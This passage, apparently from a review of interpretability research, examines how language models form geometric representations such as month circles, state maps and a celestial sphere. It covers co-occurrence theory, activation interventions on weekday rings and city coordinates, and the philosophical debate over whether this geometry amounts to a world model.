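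The researchers estimated $\sigma$ from the table, used it to predict the curves, and compared these with the actual vectors. The theory correctly predicted the frequencies of the waves and their relative sizes, but usually not their overall size. The simple version of the theory assumes that no eigenvalue is negative, but about half of the Wikipedia table's eigenvalues are. The years of the two world wars produced kinks in the curve because so many articles discuss them. They left "May" out when finding the principal components of the months, since the word is usually a verb.

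They found similar shapes in Gemma 2 2B, a Google language model, when they gave it prompts such as "In the year 1776". Years like 1735, 1835 and 1935 had unusually similar activations, probably because this model reads each digit as a separate token.

For geography, the researchers used the 48 contiguous US states. The states are unevenly spaced, so the researchers computed the predicted components numerically, using a kernel that falls exponentially with distance and has two constants they chose by eye. They compared the predictions with Wikipedia word vectors, Gemma 2 2B and EmbeddingGemma, a text-embedding model they tested only on the states. In all three, the leading components varied slowly across the map, after they excluded one in Gemma 2 2B that separated states with two-token names, such as New York and West Virginia.

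This is weaker evidence than the month circle, because the researchers judged the match by eye. If states were associated only by region, such as New England or the South, and neighbouring regions were associated with each other, the leading components would still vary slowly across the map. So the comparison can't show that distance itself determines the associations.

### The circle without the links between months

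In one test, Karkada and colleagues removed the statistics that seem to produce the circle. Their abstract describes this as deleting every sentence in which two months appear together. In the experiment, they instead set every table entry for a pair of months to 0, the value it would have if the months appeared together exactly as often as chance predicts. They then computed a vector with 1,000 entries for each of the 25,000 words.

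The months still formed a circle in the right order. The dot products between their vectors even came close to the removed entries.

The information must have come from the months' associations with other words, as an invented table with three words illustrates:

| | January | February | ski |
|---|---|---|---|
| **January** | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| **February** | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| **ski** | 1 | 1 | 2 |

If each word gets only one number, the best choice is 0.92 for both January and February and 1.31 for "ski". The product for the two months is then 0.85, although their entry in the table is 0. With three numbers per word, the vectors could reproduce the 0 exactly. The limited number of dimensions forces words with similar associations to have similar vectors.

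Karkada and colleagues propose that the time of year is a *latent variable*, an unobserved quantity that affects how often many words occur. "Ski" is more common in text about winter, and "beach" in text about summer. In their model, each word $i$ has a favourite time of year $t_i$, and its frequency at time $t$ is

$$P(i \mid t) = P(i)\,\big(1 + g(t - t_i)\big)$$

where $g$ is highest at 0 and falls symmetrically on either side. If words occur independently of one another once we know the time of year, averaging over the year gives

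$$P(i,j) = P(i)P(j)\,\big(1 + K(t_i - t_j)\big)$$

for some function $K$ that depends only on the interval. Translation symmetry now follows from the model instead of being an assumption. The model also explains why the circle survives. The eigenvalues of the seasonal waves grow with the number of seasonal words, while the months contribute only 144 entries however large the vocabulary is. With enough other seasonal words, erasing those entries barely changes the leading eigenvectors.

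The researchers checked this with much smaller tables. The 12 months and ten strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the order of the months, even with the entries between months still at 0, but the number words "one" to "seventeen" were not enough. Adding more words reduced the error, and seasonal words reduced it faster than random ones. However, the researchers used the known order of the calendar to pick the seasonal words, by comparing their vectors with those of the months. The test shows that such words contain enough information to rebuild the circle, but not that someone could have found them without knowing the calendar.

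Real words also vary in many ways unrelated to the seasons. The researchers extend the model by giving each word several yes-or-no attributes, such as whether it is plural, and prove that the seasonal waves remain separate from the directions for those attributes.

### From shifts to other symmetries

Storan and colleagues extend the theory beyond repeated shifts. A *symmetry group* is a set of transformations that can be undone and combined, such as moving every month forward by any number of places. If none of these transformations changes the co-occurrence table, the group determines which patterns can appear as components of the word vectors. These patterns come in small sets, and a transformation mixes only patterns within the same set. For calendar shifts, the constant pattern and the fastest wave each form their own set, and every other set is a cosine and a sine of the same frequency.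 The text determines how strong each set is.

They first repeated the month analysis on text8, a 17-million-word sample of Wikipedia. Replacing each entry for a pair of months with the average for all pairs the same number of months apart preserved 87% of the variation in the table, so the symmetry is approximate. The four leading eigenvalues were 2.17 and 1.59 for frequency 1, and 0.88 and 0.76 for frequency 2. Under exact symmetry, the two eigenvalues for each frequency would be equal. The square root of 2.17/1.59 is 1.17, so the circle is stretched into an oval about 17% longer than it is wide.

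The strongest ripple here has frequency 2, which was absent with the invented kernel. That kernel falls in a straight line from 3 for the same month to −3 for the opposite one, and this exact balance cancels frequency 2. A kernel that drops steeply and then flattens doesn't cancel it. A frequency 2 ripple has two peaks and two troughs, so in three dimensions it bends the circle into a saddle shape, like the edge of a Pringle crisp.

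Storan and colleagues measured the match with the average cosine between each month's predicted and actual positions. The average was 0.96, compared with 0.35 after shuffling the months' names. They kept "may" only where the neighbouring words suggested the month, which left 3,129 of its 19,115 uses. Without this step, the average was 0.90.

They also applied the theory to the major and minor chords in 371 chorales by Bach. The symmetries are transposition, which moves all the notes up or down together, and inversion, which reverses the intervals and turns major chords into minor ones. The order of these operations matters, unlike the order of calendar shifts. The vectors matched the predicted arrangement, the "circle of fifths" of music theory, with an average cosine of 0.98.

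### Waves over the night sky

For the night sky, the transformations are the rotations of a sphere, and they leave the table unchanged if the association between two objects depends only on the angle between them. If the association were exactly proportional to the cosine of that angle, the vectors would lie on an ordinary sphere, because the dot product of two points on a sphere of radius 1 is the cosine of the angle between them. The coordinates $x$, $y$ and $z$ are the three *spherical harmonics* of degree 1. Any other dependence on the angle adds harmonics of other degrees, such as the five of degree 2, which include $xy$ and $x^2 - y^2$, and the seven of degree 3. If lower degrees are stronger, the components should appear in blocks of three, five and seven.

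Storan and colleagues looked for these blocks in the activations that Berdnikov and Liokumovich released, averaged over the 25 prompts for each object. In Mistral Large 2, the first four components were mostly degree 1 and the next four mostly degree 2, followed by degree 3. Degree 1 occupied four components instead of three because the direction separating stars from constellations takes up much of the first component. The average cosine between predicted and actual positions was 0.92 for degree 1 and 0.73 for degree 2, compared with 0.12 and 0.17 after shuffling the objects.

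Five of the seven models had this structure, and in them the angle between two objects accounted for 40–58% of the variation in how similar their activations were. The figure was 24% for Mixtral-8x22B, a borderline case, and 7% for gpt-oss-120b.

Storan and colleagues conclude that the representation is a set of spherical harmonics rather than the sphere first reported. The two findings are compatible, because the degree-1 part is the sphere that Berdnikov and Liokumovich decoded. The higher degrees add ripples to it, much as the faster waves do to the month circle.

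These results show that the activations have the predicted form, but not that the form comes from text. To test whether it does, Storan and colleagues started with 24 public-domain astronomy books and kept four that passed a test of whether objects close together in the sky also appeared together in the text. One was *A Field Book of the Stars* (1907), a guide that leads the reader from object to object. The four books contain 131,000 words and mention 39 objects often enough to analyse.

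For the word vectors computed from the books, the average cosine was 0.55 for degree 1, compared with 0.22 after shuffling, and 0.39 for degree 2, compared with 0.27. The degree-1 result is less impressive because, to be selected, the books had to show a correlation between co-occurrence and the cosine of the angle, which is the pattern that produces degree 1. The books therefore show only that some writing about the stars contains enough information for a rough sphere. Text8 is about 130 times as long and showed no such correlation, partly because star names like "peacock" and "mimosa" usually mean something else.

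The weaker match may be due to the small amount of text. When Storan and colleagues simulated word counts that depended only on the angle, samples the size of the four books usually scored between 0.27 and 0.56. Matching Mistral Large 2's score of 0.92 took 32 to 64 times as much text, or roughly 4 to 8 million words. They consider it plausible that the model was trained on that much text about stargazing.

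### Layers, context and uneven timelines

Both groups prove their theorems for static word vectors and apply them to transformers because the shapes look alike. But a transformer's layers can change the geometry considerably, and the theory doesn't describe what those layers do. In Barenholtz's tests, a probe recovered latitude far better from a later layer of Llama-2-7B than from its embedding table.

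Co-occurrence alone may not determine the geometry. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to compress and reconstruct artificial data in which features occurred together according to their positions on a circle, a figure of eight or a sphere. Networks with a nonlinear step arranged the features much as purely linear ones did when only two or three dimensions were available, but differently when there were more.

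The theory also doesn't account for context. When Karkada and colleagues gave Gemma the month names alone, "May" stayed out of place through all the layers. When the names followed "The month of the year is", "May" moved towards its place on the circle over successive layers. A theory based on one vector per word can't explain this change, or why, in the study by Tiblias and colleagues, the shape of dates depended on whether the prompt was about seasons.

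The symmetry is a strong assumption, and Storan and colleagues expect many groups of words to lack it. Karkada and colleagues mention the colour wheel as a continuum that forms a loop, but did not test whether the co-occurrence of colour words depends on their difference in hue. Phrases such as "black and white" suggest that opposites can often appear together.

Years pose a related problem. Under translation symmetry, a ten-year gap has the same effect in every decade, whereas Modell and colleagues found that GPT-2 stretches recent decades on a logarithmic scale. The theory could allow for this if associations between years depended on their distance along that scale, but the years would then be unevenly spaced and the exact formulas for the waves would no longer apply. Counting how often pairs of years appear together in text like GPT-2's training data would help show whether the stretching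 comes from the text or from the model.

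## Changing the activations to test whether models use the geometry

Even if word counts explain why the months form a circle in a model's activations, the model may not use the circle. It could be a side effect of training, and the model could answer questions about months in some other way. A probe can't rule this out, because it measures what a researcher can extract from an activation, not what the later layers use.

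GPT-2's activations contain the rings of weekdays and months described earlier, but these rings help the model little in at least one task. When Engels and colleagues asked it questions such as which day comes two days after Monday, it got 8 of 49 weekday questions and 10 of 144 month questions right. Random guessing would get about 7 and 12 right.

### How an intervention works

In the simplest intervention, the researcher picks a direction $v$ of length 1 and replaces the activation $h$ at one layer with

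$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the change. The later layers then run as usual on the altered activation, and the researcher compares the model's output with its normal output. To test a curve, the researcher moves the activation to another point on the curve instead.

Any large enough change will disrupt a model, so researchers need to compare the effect with that of random changes of the same size. Random changes are a fairly weak control in a space with many dimensions. With 4,096 dimensions, a random vector of length 1 typically has a component of only about 1/64 along any given direction, so it barely changes whatever the later layers use. A stricter control would use a direction that matters for something else, such as the one separating cities from lakes.

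How the output changes also matters. If moving Lyon's activation makes "France" less likely, the intervention may only have damaged the model's information about Lyon. But damage is a poor explanation if moving the activation towards Lisbon's coordinates makes "Portugal" the most likely answer.

### Neurons that track place and time

Each neuron in an MLP layer computes a weighted sum of the residual stream and, depending on the result, adds a multiple of its output vector to the stream. Gurnee and Tegmark looked for neurons in the Llama-2 models whose input or output weights point in nearly the same direction as a probe for space or time. When they projected the activations onto these weights, the results tracked the true locations and dates for every kind of entity in their data. Since nobody had trained the neurons on coordinates or dates, Gurnee and Tegmark call this "very strong evidence"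 that the models have learned and use such features.

These neurons show that training alone can produce a weight vector that works as a rough probe. Gurnee and Tegmark also tested in two ways whether the output of Llama-2-7B depends on them.

First, they tested one time neuron, number 3,610 in layer 19, whose activation has a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. Each prompt named a famous work and its creator and ended with "was written in 19", so the next token would give the decade. They fixed the neuron at a series of values on every token and recorded the probabilities of the top five next tokens. Changing this one neuron's value was enough to change the predicted decade for all three works they tried, a song, a film and a book. They plotted the results next to those for nine other neurons in the same layer.

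Second, they set one neuron at a time to zero while the model processed Wikipedia articles, and listed the ten places where the loss increased most. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct next token. The largest increase was 2.25, which made the correct token about nine times less likely.

For one space neuron, all ten listed places in the text concern climate, and at seven of them the correct continuation is a code from the Köppen classification, such as "Aw" for a tropical savanna. For the other, five of the ten correct tokens are "Europe", and two more begin phrases like "Southern Europe". Judging by these lists, neither neuron looks much like a coordinate. A "tropical" feature and a "Europe" feature would both correlate with latitude and longitude, but they would fit the hierarchy of regions that Gurnee and Tegmark conjectured better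 than they would fit a pair of axes.

For the time neurons, most of the affected tokens are the next word of a song or album title. Only two of the ten tokens listed for neuron 3,610 are digits of a year. The neuron may therefore represent something like the era of a piece of popular culture, and help the model recall both its date and related titles. The lists contain only the most extreme cases, and Gurnee and Tegmark report no similar lists for other neurons, so we can't tell how unusual these effects are.

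### Moving a city towards or away from its coordinates

Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, tested the coordinates directly. They used two models smaller than Llama-2, DeBERTa-v2 with 1.5 billion parameters and GPT-Neo with 1.3 billion, and cities from 100 countries. After training probes for latitude and longitude, they used each probe to decide how to change an activation. The probe has an error $L$ for each city, and its gradient shows which small change to the activation would increase that error fastest. Stepping against the gradient,

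$$h_{t+1} = h_t - \frac{\partial L}{\partial h_t}$$

brings the activation closer to one from which the probe would read the true coordinates. Stepping along the gradient moves it further away.

Their first test used a separate classifier they had trained to predict a city's country from GPT-Neo's last layer. Moving the model's intermediate activations towards the city's true coordinates made this classifier steadily more accurate, moving them away made it less accurate, and random changes had no effect. They also moved the activations for Tokyo towards the coordinates of Buenos Aires. The classifier's scores for Argentina and Brazil rose and those for Japan, China and South Korea fell, but not enough to change its prediction.

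This result shows that the added information is still present in the last layer. But the classifier is in effect another probe, because it is trained to use whatever information about countries that layer contains, including information that the model does not use to choose a word.

The second test avoids this problem by using GPT-Neo's own next-word prediction. The prompt gave the city and its district, followed by "is located in the country of". Chen and colleagues changed the activation of the last token of the city's name at layer 12, taking 80 steps in one direction or the other.

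| Change in GPT-Neo's own answers | Towards the true coordinates | Away from them |
|---|---|---|
| Correct country is the top answer | +0.0018 | about −0.50 |
| Correct country is among the top five | +0.0035 | about −0.70 |
| Average score (logit) of the correct country | +0.0118 | −9.25 |

The improvements are statistically significant, but 0.0018 is about one extra correct answer for every 550 cities. Moving the activations away from the true coordinates reduced both kinds of accuracy to nearly zero. Chen and colleagues conjecture that better coordinates helped little because the model was already close to the best it could do, whereas accuracy collapsed when spatial information was removed. However, country accuracy fell by about 0.50 to nearly zero, which implies that GPT-Neo had originally named the wrong country for about half the cities. If it relied on coordinates to choose a country,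 correcting them should have fixed more of these mistakes, unless it had already chosen the country by layer 12.

Steps away from the truth also move the activation much further than the same number of steps towards it. Suppose a linear probe with squared error starts 5° from the true latitude, and each step changes its error by 10%. These numbers are invented, but the pattern holds for such probes in general. After 80 steps towards the truth, the error is about 0.001°. After 80 steps away, it is more than 10,000°, although no place has a latitude above 90°. An activation like that is unlike any the model normally produces, and it could ruin the answer whether or not the model uses latitude.

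A random change of equal size would help separate the two explanations, but Chen and colleagues report this control only for the classifier. They also score the model against the true country, a choice that *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) criticises for models trained only to predict text. Their results are compatible with the model using the coordinates, but the large effect may come from damage to the model, and the effect in the helpful direction is tiny.

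### Replacing Monday with Thursday on the ring

Weekdays and months allow a more precise test, because arithmetic on them has one correct answer and an intervention should change the model's answer to another specific one. Engels and colleagues used all 49 questions of the form "Two days from Monday is" and 144 similar questions about months. Mistral 7B got 31 of the weekday questions and 125 of the month questions right, and Llama 3 8B got 29 and 143. Both models failed at the same kind of sum written as plain modular arithmetic, such as 5 + 3 modulo 7.

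To locate the ring, they took the activations at the token for the starting day, kept the five leading principal components, and fitted a linear probe to the points

$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi a}{7},\ \sin\frac{2\pi a}{7}\right)$$

where $a$ numbers the days from 0 to 6. They then moved the activation from one day's point on this circle to another's. If the model uses the ring to answer "Two days from Monday is", moving Monday to Thursday should change its answer from Wednesday to Saturday.

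The rest of the activation could still carry the original day, and later layers might use that copy instead. Engels and colleagues therefore replaced everything outside the plane of the circle with its average over all the questions. This left a position on the circle and no other information about which day the question had mentioned. They did this for every possible replacement day or month, running 294 experiments on weekdays and 1,584 on months for each model.

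For comparison, they replaced the whole activation with the one from a question that began with the new day. In the early layers, the two-dimensional change had almost the same effect as this full replacement, and it usually did better than replacing all five principal components. The effect was clearer for weekdays than for months. It disappeared around layers 15 to 17, where the model copies the starting day to the final token. Modell's intervention on release years in Llama-2-7B lost most of its effect at a similar depth.

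They also placed the activation at points off the circle, from its centre out to twice its radius. In Mistral, the answer depended on the angle, as we would expect if the direction from the centre encodes the day.

A further experiment used the plane found without labels by the sparse autoencoder. The measure was the original answer's score minus the new answer's score, so a more negative number means a stronger effect. At layer 8 of Mistral, the autoencoder's plane gave −2.01, compared with −2.58 for the plane found by fitting a circle. When both layer 8 planes were applied at layer 6, the autoencoder's plane still gave −2.32, while the fitted one had no effect, at 0.03. The fitted plane had apparently picked up details specific to layer 8.

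These experiments show that a position on the ring is sufficient to determine which day the later layers start from, but not that it is necessary. Engels and colleagues averaged away the rest of the activation, which also removed any other encoding of the day, so we can't tell how much the model relies on such an encoding when nobody intervenes.

### Following the curve or cutting across it

Engels and colleagues moved activations straight from one day's position to another's. When Bhalla and colleagues moved activations gradually, they passed through each group's average in turn, which kept the activations close to the curve. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) compared a path along the curve with a straight line between the same endpoints.

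The researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B four tasks that involve small sums. In the two cyclic tasks, the model has to name the day or month that comes a given number of days or months after another. The other two tasks use sequences with a beginning and an end. In one, the model has to name the letter one or two places after another, and in the other it has to work out Bob's age from Alice's age and how many years older he is.

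They recorded the activation at layer 28, at the last token before the model's answer, and reduced it to 64 principal components. They averaged the activations for all questions with the same correct answer and ran a smooth curve, called a *cubic spline*, through these averages. For days and months, the curve closed into a loop.

They fitted a second curve to the model's output, which they treated as a point in a space of its own. For weekdays, that point lists the probability of each of the seven day names and the total probability of everything else. They measured the difference between two such lists, $p$ and $q$, with the *Hellinger distance*

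$$d_H(p,q) = \frac{1}{\sqrt2}\,\big\|\sqrt p - \sqrt q\,\big\|$$

which is 0 for identical lists and 1 for lists that share no possible answers. The outputs for weekdays also formed a loop. When the answer is Friday, the model gives most of the probability to Friday and much of the remainder to Thursday and Saturday, so neighbouring days have similar outputs.

Wurgaft and colleagues describe the match between the two curves as an approximate isometry. The first two columns of numbers below show the correlation between distances between activations and distances along the output curve. The last two show how far the outputs were from that curve, added up along the path, when the researchers moved the activation from one answer's average to another's.

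| Task | Correlation, along the curve | Correlation, straight line | Straying, along the curve | Straying, straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

An idealised ring of weekdays shows why the straight path does worse. Place the seven days on a circle of radius 1, about 51.4° apart, with Monday at 0° and Thursday at 154.3°. The path along the circle passes through Tuesday and Wednesday. The straight path is a *chord*, and its midpoint is

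$$\cos(77.1^\circ) \approx 0.22$$

from the centre. That point is 0.81 from both Tuesday and Wednesday, 0.97 from Monday and Thursday, and 1.22 from Saturday on the far side. It is therefore not close to any day. Halfway along the arc, by contrast, the activation would be 0.45 from Tuesday and Wednesday and 2 from Saturday.

Ordinary weekday questions don't put the activation so near the centre, because their answers are all days and the activations for each day cluster near the circle. The later layers therefore receive a combination of values that they weren't trained to handle. The days in between also take up a smaller share of the chord than of the arc. If we assign each point to the day with the nearest angle, the first 36% of the chord goes to Monday, the next 14% to Tuesday, the next 14% to Wednesday and the last 36% to Thursday. Along the arc, Tuesday and Wednesday would get a third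 each.

In Llama, probability moved in order from day to day along the curve, but on the straight path it jumped between days that are not neighbours. Near the middle of some straight paths, the combined probability of unrelated words was higher than that of any single answer of the correct type. *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, a shorter account from Goodfire, the interpretability company where several of the researchers work, shows this for weekdays, where the unrelated words are tokens that aren't days.

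Some of this agreement comes from the method. For letters and ages, the researchers supplied the correct order when they fitted the curves. Even if every letter had a random activation and a random output, curves joining them in alphabetical order would place C and Q about 14 steps apart in both spaces, and the two sets of distances would correlate almost perfectly. The weekday and month results are less affected, because the researchers ordered the activations by their angles in the first two principal components. Similarly, a path fitted through the averages for Tuesday and Wednesday is bound to produce those days on the way from Monday to Thursday. A zigzag of straight lines through the same averages might do nearly as well as the smooth curve.

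Wurgaft and colleagues also ran the test in reverse, which is more informative. They chose a path along the output curve and searched for activations that would produce those outputs, without requiring them to lie on the activation curve. The activations they found mostly lay near it anyway. The curve accounted for 0.77 of their variation for weekdays, 0.75 for months, 0.78 for letters and 0.47 for ages, while the same measure for a straight path was between 0.23 and 0.42.

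Layer 28 is close to the end of a 32-layer model, so the geometry there may mostly reflect the answer the model is about to give. The study is therefore weaker evidence of how the model calculates the answer than Engels and colleagues' experiments, which changed the starting day before the addition. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that in their simple tasks the concept and the output are the same, and that changing intermediate quantities would be more interesting.

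They also tested something closer to a map. They assigned arbitrary nouns, such as "film" and "rain", to the squares of a 5 × 5 grid and gave the model a random walk of 2,048 words across it. To predict the next word, the model had to learn from the prompt which words were neighbours. The activations formed a curved sheet with the layout of the grid. Moving the activations along one coordinate of the sheet shifted the predicted position mostly horizontally, and moving them along the other shifted it mostly vertically. A language model can therefore use a two-dimensional layout to make predictions, at least when the prompt supplies the layout and the task is to name a neighbour.

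### Objects in a described scene

In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) changed activations that represent how objects are arranged in scenes described by sentences like "The book is to the left of the cup". Unlike geography, these short descriptions don't require the model to have stored knowledge of where anything is.

The sentences used 61 everyday objects and six relations. Probes on Llama-3.2-3B identified the relation almost perfectly. After PCA, the vectors for opposites such as "left" and "right" pointed in nearly opposite directions. The sum of the vectors for "above" and "right" closely matched the vector for a diagonal position, with a cosine of 0.99. In the full activation space, that cosine was only 0.39, so this layout describes a small part of the activations.

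They then asked the model where the object was, and added the vector for a relation to its activation just before it answered. They ran 100 trials for each relation.

| Relation added | Answers that matched it |
|---|---|
| Above | 100% |
| Below | 100% |
| Left | 100% |
| Right | 79% |
| In front | 62% |
| Behind | 5% |

Overall, 74.3% of the answers matched. Tehenan and colleagues suggest that "in front of" is harder because it spans several tokens, but this doesn't explain why "behind", a single word, did far worse. They report no control with random directions. Random directions would be unlikely to produce "above" 100 times out of 100, so the missing control matters less here than in the city experiment.

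The bigger uncertainty is whether the added vector moved the object in an internal layout of the scene or only made the word "above" more likely as the next token. Either change would produce the same answers, because the answer to the question was the relation itself. A question whose answer depends on the object's new position, such as which of three objects is now the highest, would distinguish the two.

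### Calendar cycles, coordinates and colour

The causal evidence is strongest for weekdays and months. Engels et al. and Wurgaft et al. changed activations in different models and at different stages of the calculation, and in both studies the answers moved to the days or months predicted from the geometry. Modell's intervention on release dates and the intervention on the time neuron provide some evidence for years, but both interventions may have changed more than the date.

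The evidence that models use world coordinates comes mainly from the experiment by Chen and colleagues and the effects of two space neurons, which may respond to climate and to Europe. A better test would change a position within one country. For example, a researcher could move the activation for Naples north until a probe placed the city beyond Milan, then ask the model which city is further north. Both cities are in Italy, so country labels could not produce the new answer. A change of the same size in an unrelated direction would show whether damage to the activation could produce it.

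There is even less evidence that models use the geometry of colour. The comparisons with CIELAB and with human similarity ratings use distances, probes and the models' answers, without changing any activations. The method that works for weekdays would also suit the bowl of colours that Bhalla and colleagues found in Llama-3.1-8B. If the model uses that shape, moving an activation from red around the bowl should make it name orange, then yellow, then green, while moving it straight from red to green should skip some of these names or produce words that aren't colours.

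## From matching geometry to an internal world model

When researchers moved Monday's activation to Thursday's place on the ring of weekdays, the model's answers tended to move by three days too. It is tempting to say that the ring represents the week, and that the map of cities is part of a world model. The geometry alone doesn't establish either claim. The argument for them has roughly these steps:

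1. Relations among a model's activations mirror relations among things in some domain, such as the distances between cities.
2. The match is not an accident of the probe or of the labels that the researcher supplied.
3. The model exploits the match, which means that it does some task better because the match holds.
4. Therefore, the activations represent the domain.

The conclusion concerns world models only in the weak sense, so none of the premises requires a simulator.

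### Why a match is cheap

Philosophers call the relation in the first premise a *structural correspondence*, which pairs internal states with outside things so that relations among the states preserve relations among the things. The two sets of relations can be of different kinds. Iwan Williams's *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* gives the example of place cells in a rat's brain. Each cell is most active when the rat is in a particular location, and cells for adjacent locations are strongly connected. Connection strength therefore corresponds to the closeness of two places, although it isn't itself a distance.

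An old objection is that such correspondences are everywhere. The mathematician Max Newman raised a version of it against Bertrand Russell in 1928. For example, there are six ways to pair three coffee mugs of different weights with Oslo, Milan and Nairobi. One of these pairings puts the weights in the same order as the cities' latitudes, but nobody would conclude from this that the mugs represent geography.

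Researchers who study language models have less freedom than this. They can't choose which activation goes with Oslo, because it has to be the one the model computes from the word "Oslo". But they can still choose the relation. A linear probe with thousands of weights can almost always fit the latitudes of any three cities exactly, whatever the activations contain. Good scores on thousands of held-out cities make such a coincidence very unlikely, but country labels or word associations could still explain them.

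### Goodfire and Barenholtz on the same evidence

Gurnee and Tegmark asked whether language models learn a huge collection of superficial statistics or coherent representations grounded in the real world. They took their probe results as evidence for coherent representations, which they called "basic ingredients" of a world model rather than a complete one.

Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* makes the broader claim that networks are full of structure that reflects the structure of the outer world. It argues that all data, whether Reddit posts or the output of a physics simulation, come from a structured world, and that having to model an enormous amount of data with a limited number of parameters pushes a network towards internal shapes that reproduce that structure. Goodfire's examples include the circle of months.

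The company's main demonstration uses a small image model instead of a language model. The model receives a picture of a car in a valley and an instruction to accelerate left or right, and predicts the next picture. Its internal vectors for different positions of the car formed a curve. When the researchers moved a vector along this curve, the car in the predicted picture moved smoothly up and down the hill. Moving the vector in a straight line instead garbled the picture or made the car jump to another place.

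This is a world model in the strong sense, but it is an easier case than a language model because the pictures show the car directly. Text contains only what people choose to write about the world, and they write far more about some places than others.

Barenholtz agrees that text carries much of this structure, but treats that as a rival explanation. In his view, decoding alone can't distinguish a representation of the world from word associations. He makes the same argument about feelings, using sentences from a study of whether language models represent pain. When a pain sentence and a control sentence are picked at random, averaged static word vectors rank the pain sentence higher in 85–88% of cases, compared with 91–100% for 25 language models. Yet few people would say that an average of word vectors represents pain in any interesting sense.

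A table of static vectors also shows why the argument needs its third premise. If a high probe score were enough for a world model, the table would have one, even though it has no task and no later layers to exploit the information in its vectors.

The two positions are closer than they first appear. Goodfire and Barenholtz describe the same route from the world through text to the vectors, and Barenholtz doesn't rule out internal models. They also rely on different evidence, since Goodfire's case depends heavily on interventions like the one with the car, which Barenholtz explicitly leaves outside his argument.

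### What counts as exploiting a match

Williams, drawing on the philosopher Nicholas Shea, divides exploitation into two conditions. One is *causal sensitivity*, which requires later processing to respond to the internal relation. If the colours of someone's neurons happened to mirror some relation among the things around that person, those colours would still represent nothing, because no process in the brain responds to a neuron's colour.

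The other condition, *success relevance*, is that the system has to do well because of this particular match. Distances between activity patterns in a frog's brain might, by chance, mirror distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy. Even if the frog's brain were sensitive to the distances between those patterns, the asteroids would play no part in explaining how the frog catches flies.

The weekday interventions are good evidence of causal sensitivity. Williams discusses another example from Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), who studied how models answer questions about capital cities. At certain layers, the models added a vector that turned "Poland" into "Warsaw". When the researchers added the same vector in other prompts, it tended to turn "China" into "Beijing" and "Somalia" into "Mogadishu". It had no effect in 37% of cases, and in many others it only moved the right capital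 up the list of likely words.

A model can be sensitive to one relation and not another, so researchers have to test each separately. For example, a model that responds to the step from a country to its capital may not respond to the distance between two cities. The capital experiment therefore gives little support to the claim that models use a map.

### What a text predictor succeeds at

Success relevance is harder to establish for a model that handles only text. In a thought experiment, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller (2020) imagined an octopus that taps a telegraph cable between two English speakers on separate islands. After learning which signals tend to follow which, it cuts the cable and impersonates one of them. It might send sensible replies about coconuts with no way of connecting the word to the fruit. If language models are in the octopus's position, their successes seem to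 concern signals rather than the world.

Williams replies that this depends on how we describe the model's task. Suppose Poland moves its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone hears about it. A model that still completes "the capital of Poland is" with "Warsaw" is wrong about Poland, even though it has predicted the text well.

He chooses between these descriptions by looking at what training reinforced. Frogs snap at small dark things in the air, and the habit survived because those things were usually food, so a frog succeeds when it catches food. In the first stage of a language model's training, the score depends only on how probable the model made the actual next token, whether or not the text is true. Many models are then trained further on people's ratings of their answers for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness, so being right about the world affects which behaviour is reinforced.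 He concludes that a model with this further training can have the task of answering truthfully, while one without it has only the task of predicting text.

Oddly, this account implies that two models with identical weights could represent different things if they were trained differently. Someone who thinks representation depends only on how a system works now would reject that, and would need another way to define success.

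A model trained only to predict text could still represent real geography, because such a representation could be a useful intermediate step. For instance, to imitate a writer who is bad at geography, a model might start from the correct capital of Poland and then replace it with a wrong one. But it might instead go directly from "Poland" to the words that usually follow it.

Williams proposes an experiment to separate these possibilities. Researchers would adjust the activations at one layer to match the real relation more closely, then separately adjust them to match the word statistics more closely, and see which change improves the model's performance more. This works only where the real relation and the word statistics differ. He suggests Australia and Nigeria, whose names may appear more often with Sydney and Lagos than with their capitals, Canberra and Abuja.

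He applies this standard to the experiment in which Chen and colleagues moved cities towards or away from their coordinates, and makes two criticisms. They scored the answers against the true country, although nobody had trained GPT-Neo to be truthful. They also changed only the match with real geography, not the match with word statistics, so they couldn't compare the two. The second criticism seems more serious, because without that comparison the experiment can't show which match the model was using. A different scoring rule would probably change few results, since a city's true country is usually also a likely continuation of the sentence.

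### Does an origin in text rule out a map?

The geometry could be a world model even if it comes from word statistics, because how a structure arose doesn't determine what it is. Someone who learned the layout of Lisbon entirely from guidebooks would still have a map of the city and could use it to plan a walk. The latent-variable account of the months describes a similar process, in which word counts carry information about the time of year behind the text.

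A language model could often judge which cities are closer together without an internal map, by using how strongly their names are associated in text, because people tend to mention nearby cities together. This method might fail when the model has to judge whether Mexico City is closer to Madrid or to Guatemala City. Guatemala City is about 1,000 km away and Madrid about 9,000 km, but Mexico and Spain have strong links in text.

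A table of associations for a thousand cities can hold a separate number for each of the 499,500 pairs, and changing one number affects only that pair. A flat map stores 2,000 numbers, two for each city, and we can calculate every distance from them. Moving one city on the map changes its distances to all 999 others.

Word vectors lie between a full table of word statistics and a map, because training compresses a large table of associations into far fewer numbers. The compressed table could be both a summary of word statistics and a map if its leading dimensions matched geography and the model used them to answer questions about places. In static vectors for places, the leading dimensions match geography only roughly.

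### Tests that could separate a map from associations

A model with an internal map should be able to locate an unfamiliar place. Suppose a prompt introduces an invented town 100 km north of Lyon and asks whether it is closer to Dijon or Grenoble. Lyon is about 95 km from Grenoble and 175 km from Dijon, so a model that simply treated the town as similar to Lyon would answer Grenoble. The correct answer is Dijon, which is about 75 km from the town, while Grenoble is nearly 180 km away.

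This would test transfer more directly than the probes that failed on unseen continents, because a curved map could also explain those failures. The Airbnb study came closer because its models had to describe parts of a city that were missing from their extra training.

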